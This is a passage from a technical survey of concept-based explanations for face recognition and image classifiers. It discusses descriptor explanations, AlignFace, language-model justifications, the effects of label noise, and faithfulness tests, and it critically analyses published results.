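where *M*ᵢⱼ is the dot product of rows *i* and *j* of *W*. The sum has 120 × 120 = 14,400 terms, and most of them pair different descriptors, such as thick eyebrows in A with a pointed chin in B. No single term is the contribution of thick eyebrows. For a match, the published explanations show descriptors that are prominent and close in both photographs, and for a non-match, the components that differ most. This selection uses the shares but not *W*, so a descriptor can appear in the explanation even if it hardly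 affects the similarity.

Having to use the descriptors made the system much less accurate. Across five standard collections, it judged an average of 89.50% of pairs correctly, compared with 97.11% for AdaFace, so it made 3.6 times as many errors. The gap was small on Labeled Faces in the Wild (98.38% against 99.82%) and large on AgeDB, a collection for testing recognition across ages (81.18% against 98.05%). Yalavarthi and Ratha conclude that explanations don't significantly affect performance, but these figures contradict that conclusion.

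It is also uncertain whether the scores track the descriptors. No face collection has labels for them, so the researchers relied on CLIP's ability to match words and pictures, then trained parts of the model on identity alone. Such training can push any identifying information into the scores, as with leakage in other bottleneck models. The researchers monitored this with CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include airplanes and frogs. Retraining the whole image encoder raised face accuracy to 94.80%, but CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.91% to 12.59%, so it could no longer reliably match words to pictures. The version they chose kept 94.27% on CIFAR-10. That rules out a general collapse but doesn't show that the model can tell a straight eyebrow from a rounded one. The paper gives examples of its face explanations but doesn't measure how often the descriptors are right.

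### Modelling how people compare faces

*AlignFace* (Huang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) instead aims to predict how similar two faces look to people. It is meant for evaluating edited faces, for instance by estimating whether people would still recognise someone after a privacy filter.

They first collected a dataset called FACETS, which contains 480 sets of three pictures: a photograph of one of 120 people and two edited versions of it. Each edit changed between 3 and 15 of 20 attributes. Thirteen of the attributes concern parts and surfaces, such as eyebrow thickness and skin colour. The other seven concern layout and outline, such as jaw width and the distance between the pupils.

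In one study, 78 participants chose which edited version of a face looked more like the original. In another, 611 participants made the same choice while considering a single attribute, such as lip colour. Both studies excluded cases where between 30% and 70% of people chose the same picture, which left 8,880 judgments of whole faces and 72,450 of attributes. The data therefore contain few difficult comparisons.

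AlignFace processes a pair of photographs in three stages. A vision-language model encodes both photographs and the name of an attribute, and an attention layer uses the name to pick out the relevant differences. A bottleneck then reduces these to one distance *c*ᵢ per attribute. Finally, an additive rule computes the overall distance:

*d* = σ(β + *f*₁(*c*₁) + *f*₂(*c*₂) + … + *f*₂₀(*c*₂₀)).

Each *f*ᵢ is a learned curve that never falls as the distance increases, β is a constant, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) maps the total to between 0 and 1. Training fits the attribute distances to the attribute judgments, freezes them, and then fits the curves to the judgments of whole faces. In each set of three, the rejected picture should be at least 0.05 farther from the original than the chosen one.

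Of the three concepts in the explanation of photographs A and B, only eyebrow thickness is on AlignFace's list. Hair type and glasses are not, and Huang and colleagues excluded photographs with glasses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a small version has β = −0.2 and three attributes.

| Attribute | Distance between A and B | Value of its curve |
|---|---|---|
| Eyebrow thickness | 0.1 | −0.8 |
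| Hair length | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Jaw width | 0.5 | +0.4 |

The total is −1.1, which gives an overall distance of 0.25, so people should find the faces fairly similar. If the difference in hair length doubled to 0.4 and the value of its curve rose to +0.9, the total would be 0.3 and the distance 0.57. The model uses curves because a straight line through the origin couldn't produce that jump. A plain weighted sum also agreed with people less often in the experiments.

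This explanation accounts exactly for the distance AlignFace computes. It doesn't explain why the face recognition system gave the pair 0.62, because that system wasn't used to calculate the distance. AlignFace is a separate model applied to the same photographs, and it was trained on people's judgments of appearance rather than on a recogniser's scores.

AlignFace agreed with people on 87.0% of the test cases, compared with about 75% for ArcFace and 70% for FaceNet (guessing would give 50%). Huang and colleagues attribute the recognisers' lower scores to smaller training sets and a lack of training on language. Another possible reason is that all three pictures in a set derive from a photograph of the same person, and recognition networks learn to ignore many differences between pictures of one person. AlignFace's lead of seven to eight points over CLIP and DreamSim, a general measure of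 visual similarity, was not statistically significant, but it has the clearer advantage that people can read its rule.

People also seem to rely on different features from those in the invented explanation of photographs A and B. Huang and colleagues fitted additive curves directly to people's choices. When participants judged faces of their own ethnic group, hair length accounted for 20% of the total importance, facial proportions for 16% and eyebrow thickness for only 3%. For faces of another group, hair length fell to 7%, while skin colour rose from 1.5% to 7%. An attribute's importance also depends on how strongly the edits changed it. All 20 attributes together accounted for only about half of the variation in people's choices.

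When Huang and colleagues edited one attribute at a time, AlignFace's attribute distances correlated strongly with measurements between landmarks on the face. The correlation was 0.92 for eyebrow thickness and 0.89 for the distance between the pupils, and the median over the nine attributes tested was 0.947. They didn't check the other 11 attributes, which include skin texture and hair colour, in this way.

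Agreement with people on single attributes was lower, averaging 79%. Jaw width was among the worst attributes here, although its correlation with the physical measurement was 0.947. A model can evidently measure jaws well and still wrongly predict which of two jaws people will find more similar to a third. The physical check was also easier because only one attribute changed at a time.

### Explanations in sentences

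Vision-language models can describe the comparison in ordinary prose. In VerLM, which Hannan and colleagues trained on generated descriptions, a face recognition network turns each photograph into a vector. Further layers convert the two vectors into input for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which writes whether the faces match and why.

Both therefore come from the same model, but this model doesn't decide by comparing two templates with a threshold, as a verification system does. Hannan and colleagues report that the original face network is 99.65% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, but they give no accuracy figure for VerLM's own verdicts.

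General-purpose models can now compare two faces and explain their answers without special training. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, gave four open models 200,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild; half of the pairs showed the same person. Each model returned a similarity score from 0 to 1 and a written justification. The researchers then gave two models' answers to a third model, with or without the justifications and the photographs, and the third model made the final decision.

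In the table, the equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of pairs. The last column shows how many genuine pairs the system rejects when it accepts 0.01% of impostor pairs.

| System | Equal error rate | Genuine pairs rejected at the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 5.62% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 4, the best single model | 1.30% | 21.4% |
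| Best combination using scores only | 1.17% | 22.0% |
| Best combination using scores and photographs | 1.08% | 27.6% |
| Best combination using scores, photographs and justifications | 1.06% | 30.5% |

The first column's comparison, in which the language models look far better than AdaFace, is doubtful. AdaFace's usual accuracy on this collection is 99.82%. Here it rejected about 6% of genuine pairs whether it accepted 0.1% or 0.01% of impostors, so some genuine pairs must have failed almost regardless of the threshold. The software that crops faces for AdaFace may have picked the wrong person in photographs that show several people. The language models received uncropped photographs and may have seen public datasets like this one in training, as Estrada-Real and colleagues acknowledge. At the strict setting, which is closer to how deployed systems operate, AdaFace was still much better.

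The justifications hardly improved accuracy, lowering the equal error rate from 1.08% to 1.06%, but they sometimes influenced the final decision. When one model gave a pair 0.95 and another gave it 0.00, a third model given both justifications but not the photographs usually favored the lower score. When given only the scores, it mostly averaged them.

That doesn't show that a justification gives the real reasons for its own model's score. In the published example of the output format, the score comes before the justification. These models write from left to right, so the score was fixed before the model wrote the justification. If an operator uses such a model to explain a match declared by AdaFace, the justification comes from a second model given the same photographs, and the features it names can be present in both faces without having affected AdaFace's score.

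### Do the sentences invent features?

A written explanation can describe features that aren't there. This is easiest to check when the model writing it receives all the facts as a table. In the 2025 extension of the region method, Doh and colleagues gave three small language models the ten contributions from their 64% example and asked for a short explanation. All three made mistakes about which regions were similar.

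| Region | Contribution | CodeLlama | Zephyr | Beagle14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left side of the nose | +0.0003 (similar) | different | similar | different |
| Centre of the forehead | −0.0002 (different) | both | similar | similar |
| Right cheek | −0.0001 (different) | both | different | similar |

"Both" means that CodeLlama listed the region among the differences and then described it as a similarity in the next sentence. Beagle14 got all three of these regions wrong, yet survey participants liked its text best, giving it about 43% of the votes. The researchers acknowledge the errors. Stronger models should copy a ten-line table more reliably, but the survey result would still be a concern, because participants saw only the finished text and favored its style and structure.

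VerLM's errors are harder to detect because it works from face vectors instead of a table. Its published examples suggest that it often uses stock phrases. Six outputs that declare a match all describe "almond-shaped dark brown eyes" and a straight nose. One of them is for a bald man whose eyes are "piercing blue" in the reference description, and it also lists slight differences in hair colour and style between his two photographs. Two other pairs received identical explanations, which describe both people in the pair as having dark brown hair and a defined jawline, then cite differences in hair colour and facial structure as reasons they can't be the same person.

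Hannan and colleagues added a term to the training loss to discourage such generic text. Their evaluation can't show whether the term worked, because stock phrases can score well if the reference descriptions also contain them.

There is less evidence on how often the newer general-purpose models invent features. Estrada-Real and colleagues looked for invented attributes, among other faults, but they inspected selected cases by hand and report no rate. They cite a 2026 study in which Sony, Jain and Ross gave language models a face recognition system's score and decision as well as the photographs. The models' verdicts became more accurate, but their explanations still referred to invented or unverifiable attributes.

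A description with no invented features can still support a wrong decision. Gemma gave two different people a similarity score of 0.92 and described their eyes, noses and mouths as almost the same. Estrada-Real and colleagues judged this justification specific and grounded in the photographs. The two people did look alike, but the features they shared weren't distinctive enough to identify anyone.

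The sentences were more useful when they revealed that a model had made the wrong comparison. In one case, two models scored a pair 0.0 and 0.1, and the third, Ovis, then scored it 0.9. Ovis's justification shows that it had compared two people standing side by side in the first photograph. In another case, Gemma identified from the photographs and justifications that both earlier models had compared the wrong people. Scores alone would not have revealed these mistakes, but an operator can catch them by checking which faces the text describes, without having to trust its explanation of why they match.

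## How do errors in the concept variables damage an explanation?

An explanation of a face match presents its concept values as facts about the two photographs, but they come from detectors that make mistakes. Suppose a detector for one attribute is right with probability *a* on any photograph, and its mistakes on different photographs are independent. Given two photographs of one person whose attribute hasn't changed, the detector reports a false difference if it is right about one photograph and wrong about the other. That can happen in two ways, so the probability is

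*a*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)*a* = 2*a*(1 − *a*).

The formula gives 12% for eyebrow thickness, which the 2009 classifiers of Kumar and colleagues recognised with 93.4% accuracy, and 43% for curly hair, which they recognised with 68.9% accuracy. At 64.5% accuracy it gives 46%, and pure guessing would give 50%. The formula also gives the chance of missing a real difference between two strangers.

Long lists of attributes make the problem worse. With 20 attributes at 90% accuracy, each has an 18% chance of showing a false difference, so two photographs of the same person will show 3.6 false differences on average. The chance of no false differences is about 2%. If two of the 20 attributes really had changed, the explanation would list on average 1.6 real differences and 3.2 false ones.

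Mistakes on two photographs often aren't independent. Suppose the eyebrow detector mistakes dark glasses frames for thick eyebrows. If someone with thin eyebrows wears such glasses in both photographs, the detector makes the same mistake twice and finds no difference. The explanation then attributes the match to thick eyebrows that the person doesn't have. This kind of error is harder to notice because the detector's results for the two photographs agree.

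### Random errors in the training labels

Detectors also learn from labels that contain errors. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, cite a check of ImageNet's animal pictures that found wrong class labels on 12% of the validation images, and they expect concept labels to be worse. Correct labels can also become wrong during training. Developers routinely crop pictures at random, which can remove a bird's beak while the label for its beak colour stays the same.

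The simplest model of such noise flips each yes-or-no label with probability *r*. If the concept is present with probability *p* in pictures of a certain kind, their labels will be "yes" with probability

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*p*.

As long as *r* is below ½, *p*′ rises with *p*, and *p*′ is ½ when *p* is ½. With unlimited data, a detector trained on the flipped labels would therefore rank pictures in the same order and give the same yes-or-no answers as one trained on the true labels.

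Real data are limited, however, and flipped labels multiply the contrast between pictures by 1 − 2*r*. At *r* = 0.4, pictures that certainly lack the concept have a *p*′ of 0.4 and pictures that certainly show it have 0.6, so only a fifth of the contrast remains. The number of examples needed to detect a difference grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so detecting this one takes about 25 times as many examples as it would with correct labels. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, half the contrast remains and about four times as many examples are needed.

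Label errors do the most damage to rare concepts. If a concept is present in 5% of images and *r* is 0.4, then 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% of the images have a correct "yes" label and 0.95 × 0.4 = 38% have a false one. Only about 7% of the "yes" labels are correct. A detector that can't yet tell the images apart does best by giving every image the average label, 0.41, which counts as "absent".

### Flipped labels in a bird classifier

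Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of flipping labels for the CUB bird photographs, using the same 112 concepts as Koh and colleagues. For independent training, they retrained a whole image network, InceptionV3, to predict the concepts and separately fitted a linear classifier to predict species from the concept labels. Flipping only the concept labels did almost as much damage as flipping both the concept and species labels.

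| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

When 40% of the labels were flipped, species accuracy fell from 74.3% to 4.0%, although concept accuracy fell by only 11 points. With that drop, the number of wrong concepts per photograph rises from about 4 to about 16, and most of the errors are in particular concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy drops by more than the average, as about 23% of the concepts did. At 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the others. Mostly the same concepts were susceptible when the researchers repeated the experiment with different random flips. For 189 of the 200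 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all susceptible.

The researchers suspect that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, but the rarity of most concepts suggests another explanation. Most species lack most of the 112 features, so a detector that defaults to "absent" is still right about the missing features but wrong about the ones the bird has, which are also the ones that identify the species. This would explain why accuracy on the susceptible concepts fell below 50%, whereas guessing alone would not.

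The noise also changed the explanation of what defines a species. When the labels were clean, the most influential concepts for Le Conte's sparrow included "white upperparts" and "grey back". Their order was largely the same at 20% noise. At 40%, "grey back" had almost no weight, and "orange upper tail" counted against the species.

Correcting the concepts by hand can't repair these weights. When a user corrects every concept, any remaining mistakes must come from the final classifier, and at 40% noise it still misidentified 47% of the birds. The clean model did better without any corrections. A few wrong corrections also clearly reduced the accuracy of the noisy models but hardly affected the clean one.

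The damage was smaller on AwA2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 animal species with 85 attributes. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 82.3% at 20% noise and to 41.9% at 40%. AwA2 has about 750 photographs per species, compared with about 60 in CUB, so random errors have more chance to average out.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

The independently trained bird model is only 4% accurate, so its failure is obvious. Joint training, which adjusts the concepts and the final classifier together, hides the problem. At 40% noise, a jointly trained model identified 50.1% of the birds, but its concept accuracy was only 57.3%. On AwA2, it identified 81.7% of the animals with a concept accuracy of 57.4%. Leakage makes this possible, because the concept scores can still carry information about the species. A user would see a fairly accurate classifier whose stated reasons are often false.

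Labels written by a language model had a similar effect. Park and colleagues asked the ChatGPT of the time to fill in CUB's list of concepts for each species. By their measure, its answers agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time, yet a bottleneck trained on them was 68.5% accurate, 5.8 points below the original. ChatGPT had labelled species rather than photographs, and a false list can identify a species as well as a true one if no other species has the same list. The bottleneck's explanations will then repeat ChatGPT's mistakes.

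### Training and correcting under noise

Park and colleagues propose two remedies. During training, they use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights *w* at which the loss *L* stays low even if the weights change slightly:

minimise over *w*: max over |ε| ≤ ρ of *L*(*w* + ε).

At each step, training moves a distance ρ from *w* in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there and uses it to update *w*. An analysis of a small linear bottleneck shows that this method acts partly as a penalty on large activations and weights, which should limit the influence of mislabelled examples.

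SAM raised species accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0% without label noise, from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise, and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. The gain was largest without noise, so SAM seems to improve this model's training in general rather than counter noise specifically.

The other remedy directs human corrections to the concepts the model is least sure about. For a concept score *ĉ*, the uncertainty is the entropy

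*H*(*ĉ*) = −*ĉ* log *ĉ* − (1 − *ĉ*) log(1 − *ĉ*),

which is highest at *ĉ* = 0.5. At 20% noise, correcting ten random concepts raised accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%, while correcting the ten most uncertain ones raised it to 82.0%. Adding SAM brought it to 85.1%. At 40% noise, the same combination reached only 12.4%. The method also depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong. If a detector is confident that dark frames are thick eyebrows, that error will be near the bottom of the list.

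Penaloza and colleagues change the loss for the concepts instead. They borrow from preference optimisation, a family of methods that developers use to tune language models on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. Their version assumes only that the label *c* is better than a value *c*′ drawn at random from the model's own prediction:

loss = −log σ(log π(*c*) − log π(*c*′)).

Here π(*c*) is the probability the model gives to the value *c*, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, as in AlignFace. If the drawn value equals the label, the two terms cancel, so the loss is constant and the label does not update the model. If it differs, the loss becomes −log π(*c*), the usual loss for yes-or-no labels. Training therefore skips a label with probability π(*c*), and the average size of an update falls from 1 − π(*c*) to (1 − π(*c*))².

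Penaloza and colleagues prove that noisy labels disturb the gradient less under this loss than under the usual one. But the new loss also shrinks the updates from correct labels, so the proof doesn't show that noise has less influence relative to correct labels. When the model gives a label a probability of 0.6, the average update falls from 0.4 to 0.16, but when a label is flipped and the model gives it only 0.1, the update falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The method shrinks updates from small disagreements much more than those from large ones, which are more likely to indicate a flipped label.

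The formula also implies less confident scores. If 90% of similar pictures have the label "yes", the usual loss leads to a score of 0.9, while the new loss leads to 0.75, where the opposing updates balance (0.9 × 0.25² = 0.1 × 0.75²).

The experimental results are more encouraging than the proof. In one test on CUB, Penaloza and colleagues altered labels within groups of related concepts, much as an annotator might confuse brown wings with red ones. They trained the models jointly. Concept AUC is the AUC of the concept scores, averaged over the concepts.

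| Groups altered | Species accuracy, usual loss | Species accuracy, preference loss | Concept AUC, usual loss | Concept AUC, preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 0.757 | 0.804 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.652 | 0.695 |

The preference loss did better in every row, but it protected the species predictions much more than the concepts meant to explain them. As noise rose from 10% to 40%, its species accuracy fell by less than two points, while its concept AUC fell from 0.941 to 0.695.

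### Comparing with a whole list of concepts

A detector trained on good labels will still get some concepts wrong on new pictures, and the final classifier can limit the damage. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, replace the weighted sum with a prototype for each class, a list that records each concept as present (1) or absent (0). The model chooses the class whose prototype is closest to the concept scores:

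distance = |*ĉ*₁ − *p*₁| + |*ĉ*₂ − *p*₂| + … + |*ĉ*ₖ − *p*ₖ|.

In their example, a prototype has the values (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and a picture's scores are (0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 1, 0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2). The distance is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.4. The seventh concept, which is absent from the prototype but scores 0.5 in the picture, accounts for more than a third of the distance.

An error in one concept can change this distance by at most 1, whereas in a weighted sum it can change the result by as much as the concept's weight. When the researchers pushed random concept scores to the wrong side of 0.5, the prototype classifier stayed more accurate than logistic regression, a standard weighted-sum classifier, on all three datasets. It lost little accuracy on unaltered scores, with 76.0% on birds against 76.5% for logistic regression, and 64.8% on skin lesions against 66.3%.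 This test added errors only after training, so it doesn't show that prototypes would stay accurate with the flipped training labels in Park and colleagues' experiment.

The prototype classifier can also decline to answer. It uses a set of calibration pictures to find a cutoff distance, chosen so that 95% of them lie within it of their own class's prototype. For a new picture, it returns every class whose prototype is within that distance, which may be none. In theory, the returned classes should include the right one at least 95% of the time. But on birds, the classifier returned no class for 53.3% of the pictures, compared with 29.5% for logistic regression, so it can have included the right species for at most 46.7%. The theoretical rate holds only if new pictures resemble the calibration pictures, and Zhang and colleagues note that accuracy was well below the training level on the bird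 test pictures.

### Random concepts that classify well

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested an extreme case of the separation between accurate answers and accurate concepts. They built post-hoc bottlenecks with random directions as the concept vectors and trained only the final linear classifier.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with real concepts did only marginally better than those with the same number of random concepts. The results on birds, CIFAR-10 and synthetic shapes were similar.

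A small example shows why. Suppose a layer has two activations, 3 for stripes and 1 for grass, and the original network computes the zebra logit as 2 × stripes − 1 = 5. Two arbitrary mixtures replace the activations:

- *s*₁ = stripes + grass = 4
- *s*₂ = stripes − grass = 2

Since *s*₁ + *s*₂ is twice the stripes value, a new classifier can reproduce the network's logit for every picture by computing *s*₁ + *s*₂ − 1, which is 5 in this example. If a developer had named the mixtures "tail" and "hooves", the explanation would attribute 4 points to the tail and 2 to the hooves, and these reasons would be meaningless even though the calculation was exact.

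This works in general when there are enough mixtures. If the activations of real pictures vary in only *m* independent directions, *m* random concepts are almost certain to preserve all the information, and a linear classifier can undo the mixing. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a known theorem to show that if the activations instead lie on a curved surface with *m* dimensions, the number of random concepts needed grows in proportion to *m* but only with the logarithm of the number of activations. A few hundred concepts can therefore be enough even for a layer with thousands of activations.

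### When label errors cancel out

Since task accuracy is such weak evidence about the concepts, Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when imperfect labels still lead to the right concept projection. Their analysis covers linear projections, with or without a function, such as the sigmoid, that turns scores into probabilities.

Training on the available labels *c̃* stops when no change to the weights reduces the loss. For every activation *f*ⱼ, this means that the average of (prediction − *c̃*) × *f*ⱼ over the pictures is zero. If the same weights are also the best ones for the true labels *c*\*, the average of (prediction − *c*\*) × *f*ⱼ must be zero as well. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the prediction and leaves

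average of (*c̃* − *c*\*) × *f*ⱼ = 0, for every activation *f*ⱼ.

This is the orthogonality condition. Perfect labels satisfy it because every error is zero, but imperfect labels can satisfy it if their errors cancel out against each activation.

Suppose an activation for water is 2, 2, 0 and 0 in four pictures, and only the first picture shows a boat. A labeller that marks a boat wherever there is water makes errors of 0, +1, 0 and 0. The average product of activation and error is 2/4 = 0.5, so training will give water too much weight in the concept "boat". More pictures of the same kind won't help, because the labeller will make the same mistake on them.

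Random flips don't strictly satisfy the condition either. They turn some true "yes" labels into "no" and some true "no" labels into "yes", so the error is on average −*r* where the concept is present and +*r* where it is absent. But the flip formula shows that this only pulls the scores towards ½ without moving any across it, so with enough data the yes-or-no answers remain correct.

### Eight sources of concepts

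Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements, a dataset of synthetic coloured shapes from earlier work on concept vectors, because it gives every concept's true value. The task was to sort pictures of single objects into 36 classes defined by shape, colour and texture. They compared two final classifiers. One learned from the concept scores, as usual. The other, an oracle, applied the correct rule for getting from true concepts to classes, so it could succeed only if each score measured the concept it was named after.

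| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Learned classifier | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures of several objects that all show the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Pictures of several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
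| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The methods in the first four rows learned from correctly labelled pictures of different kinds, and those in the last four learned from task pictures with imperfect labels. DINOv3 is another image model, and Grounding DINO finds objects that match a phrase. Guessing would give about 3%.

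The learned classifier was almost perfect in every row, so you can't tell from its accuracy that some of the concepts are wrong. Concept accuracy doesn't reliably predict the oracle's result either. When every object in the pictures showed the concept, only 70% of the concept values were right, but the oracle still reached 99%. A likely reason is that the scores ranked the concepts correctly and only the cut-off between "yes" and "no" was wrong.

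### Why random noise was harmless here

Flipping a quarter of the labels lowered the oracle's score by only two points. The concept projection agreed with just 75% of its training labels, as expected if it had recovered the true labels and ignored the flips. In Park and colleagues' bird experiment, by contrast, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 50.3% at 20% noise and to 23.3% at 30%.

The experiments differ in several ways that could account for this. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained only a linear layer on frozen activations, while Park and colleagues retrained the entire network. The linear layer has too few parameters to memorise many flipped labels. In Park and colleagues' jointly trained bird models, concept accuracy stayed within about four points of the share of unflipped labels at every noise level, as one might expect if the networks had memorised wrong labels along with right ones.

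The concepts are also easier to learn on Elements, where each picture shows one clean shape on a white background. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, and many of its concepts are rare, so flipped labels easily outnumber the real positive ones.

Finally, the oracle already has the correct rule, while Park and colleagues' final classifier learned its rule from flipped concept labels. When they trained it on the predicted concept scores, accuracy at 30% noise rose from 23.3% to 47.0%, so much of the damage came from training the classifier on flipped labels. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time. Training a linear layer on frozen activations with flipped CUB labels would show how much depends on retraining the network.

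### Why the labeller with the lowest correlation did worst

To detect systematic errors, Schmalwasser and colleagues correlate each concept's label errors with each activation. Random flips gave correlations close to zero. All three labelling models' errors were clearly correlated with the activations, on both Elements and birds. The average correlation on Elements was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which makes Grounding DINO the best labeller by this measure. The order is reversed in the oracle's results, which were 4% for Grounding DINO, 54% for CLIP and 78% for DINOv3.

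One probable reason is that a correlation leaves out part of the orthogonality condition, because it subtracts the averages of the errors and the activations before comparing them. Suppose an activation averages 2, and a labeller misses a concept in a third of the pictures, regardless of the activation's value. The correlation is zero, but the average of error times activation is −⅓ × 2 = −0.67, so the condition fails. A correlation also doesn't reflect the size of the errors, since halving all of them leaves it unchanged. Schmalwasser and colleagues measure the size of the errors separately, but they rank the labellers only by the correlation.

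Grounding DINO's mistakes fit this pattern. It labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but often missed other concepts that were present, probably because it had learned from natural photographs rather than geometric shapes. If there are ten concepts and each object has three, a labeller that always answers "absent" is right about seven of the ten, but the oracle cannot use its answers to identify the object. Grounding DINO had 85% concept accuracy and 4% task accuracy, almost the same as the bird model at 40% noise, and probably for the same reason.

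### Correct labels on the wrong pictures

The abstract patterns had correct labels, and the concept vectors learned from them were 98% accurate on other patterns of the same kind. On the task's pictures, their accuracy fell to 77% and the oracle's accuracy fell to 21%. A vector that separates striped wallpaper from plain wallpaper may not separate a striped square from a plain one. Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning the pictures change but the definition of the concept doesn't.

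Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate the shift by training a classifier to tell the two collections apart from the network's activations. If it makes errors at a rate ε, the estimated divergence is

*d* ≈ 2(1 − 2ε).

It is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never errs. A theorem from earlier work then limits the error of the concept projection on the task:

task error ≤ error on the concept pictures + *d*/2 + sampling error + λ,

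where λ is the combined error of the best single projection for both collections. The bound is loose. If the classifier confuses the collections 10% of the time, *d*/2 is 0.8, and the theorem allows the error to rise by 80 percentage points.

The divergence is more useful for comparing collections. Its correlation with the actual rise in error was above 0.9 across the four kinds of pictures in Elements. It was above 0.85 in a test with CUB and Broden (a collection of labelled objects, parts and textures), but that test covered only the four possible pairings of the two collections. A developer can calculate the divergence without concept labels for the task's own pictures, so they could use it to check whether an eyebrow detector trained on celebrity portraits is likely to work on security camera images.

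Labels can differ in meaning between the two collections even when the divergence is low. To compare CUB with Broden, Schmalwasser and colleagues had to match "bill" with "beak" and "upperparts" with "body". A bird with a grey back and a white belly has grey upperparts, but its body is both grey and white. The divergence doesn't detect such a mismatch because it compares only the pictures.

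## How can one test whether a concept explanation reflects the model?

Deletion tests remove the concepts that an explanation ranks as important and measure how much the model's output changes. Surrogate tests leave the input unchanged and compare an output computed from the explanation with the model's real output. For photographs A and B, a deletion test might edit the glasses out of photo A and check whether the similarity rises by 0.05, as the table implies. A surrogate test would compare the explanation's sum with the system's score (0.55 and 0.62 for this pair) across many pairs.

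### Removing concepts

In the zebra network from the first section, setting the stripe activation to 0 lowers the logit from 7 to 1, while setting the leg activation to 0 lowers it only to 5. An explanation that ranks stripes first does well in a deletion test because removing stripes first makes the logit fall fastest. But the test depends only on the ranking, so an explanation that assigns 4.1 points to stripes and 3.9 to legs would get the same result as the correct one, which assigns 6 and 2.

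Researchers also remove concepts in different ways. Kumar and Ahuja point out that ACE paints segments grey, MCD fills the gap with generated background, HU-MCD masks the region inside the network, and CRAFT sets the concept's score to zero and rebuilds the activations. Nearly every new method came with its own test, so scores from different papers aren't comparable.

Their first objection to deletion is that nobody knows how to remove one concept without affecting others. Suppose the vector for thick eyebrows is (1, 0), the vector for glasses is (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph has activations (2, 1), which gives both concepts a score of 2. Subtracting the eyebrow component leaves (0, 1), and the score for glasses falls to 0.8. Any change in the output is then partly due to the lower score for glasses.

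The second objection is that the altered input may be unlike anything the network has seen, so the network's response may have little to do with its normal behaviour. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs so that the explanations would not show its dependence on undesirable features in realistic inputs.

This objection matters most when researchers delete pixels or activations in early layers. The last layer is usually a weighted sum, which works the same way whether or not the activations are realistic, so setting stripes to zero there removes exactly the 6 points they contributed.

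### Recomputing the output with a sum

Two earlier surrogate tests, published with ICE and ConceptSHAP, rebuild the activations from the concept scores, and ConceptSHAP's test uses a small trained network to do this. Both tests are flawed because they leave out the importance scores that people see in the explanation and measure the error on only one class per picture.

Kumar and Ahuja's replacement, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), is a sum that a reader could work out by hand:

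*ŷ*ᵢ = αᵢ₁*s*ᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂*s*ᵢ₂ + … + αᵢₖ*s*ᵢₖ.

Here *s*ᵢ₁ is the picture's score on the first concept for class *i*, αᵢ₁ is that concept's importance, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the recomputed logit without the class's constant. A network's final layer already has this form. The zebra weights (2, 0, 1) have a length of 2.24, and the activations (3, 1, 2) score 3.58 along the weights' direction. Multiplying the length by the score gives 8, and adding the constant of −1 gives the correct logit of 7.

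SURF has two error measures:

- logit error = average of |*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ| over all pictures and classes
- probability error = average over the pictures of ½ (|*p*₁ − *p̂*₁| + |*p*₂ − *p̂*₂| + …)

The second compares the class probabilities *p* from the network with the probabilities *p̂* from the surrogate. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability assigned to the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja use both measures because each has a limitation. Logits have no fixed scale, so an error of 3 may be large in one network and small in another. Probabilities have a fixed scale, but the top class dominates them and can hide errors in the others.

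### Perfect and random explanations

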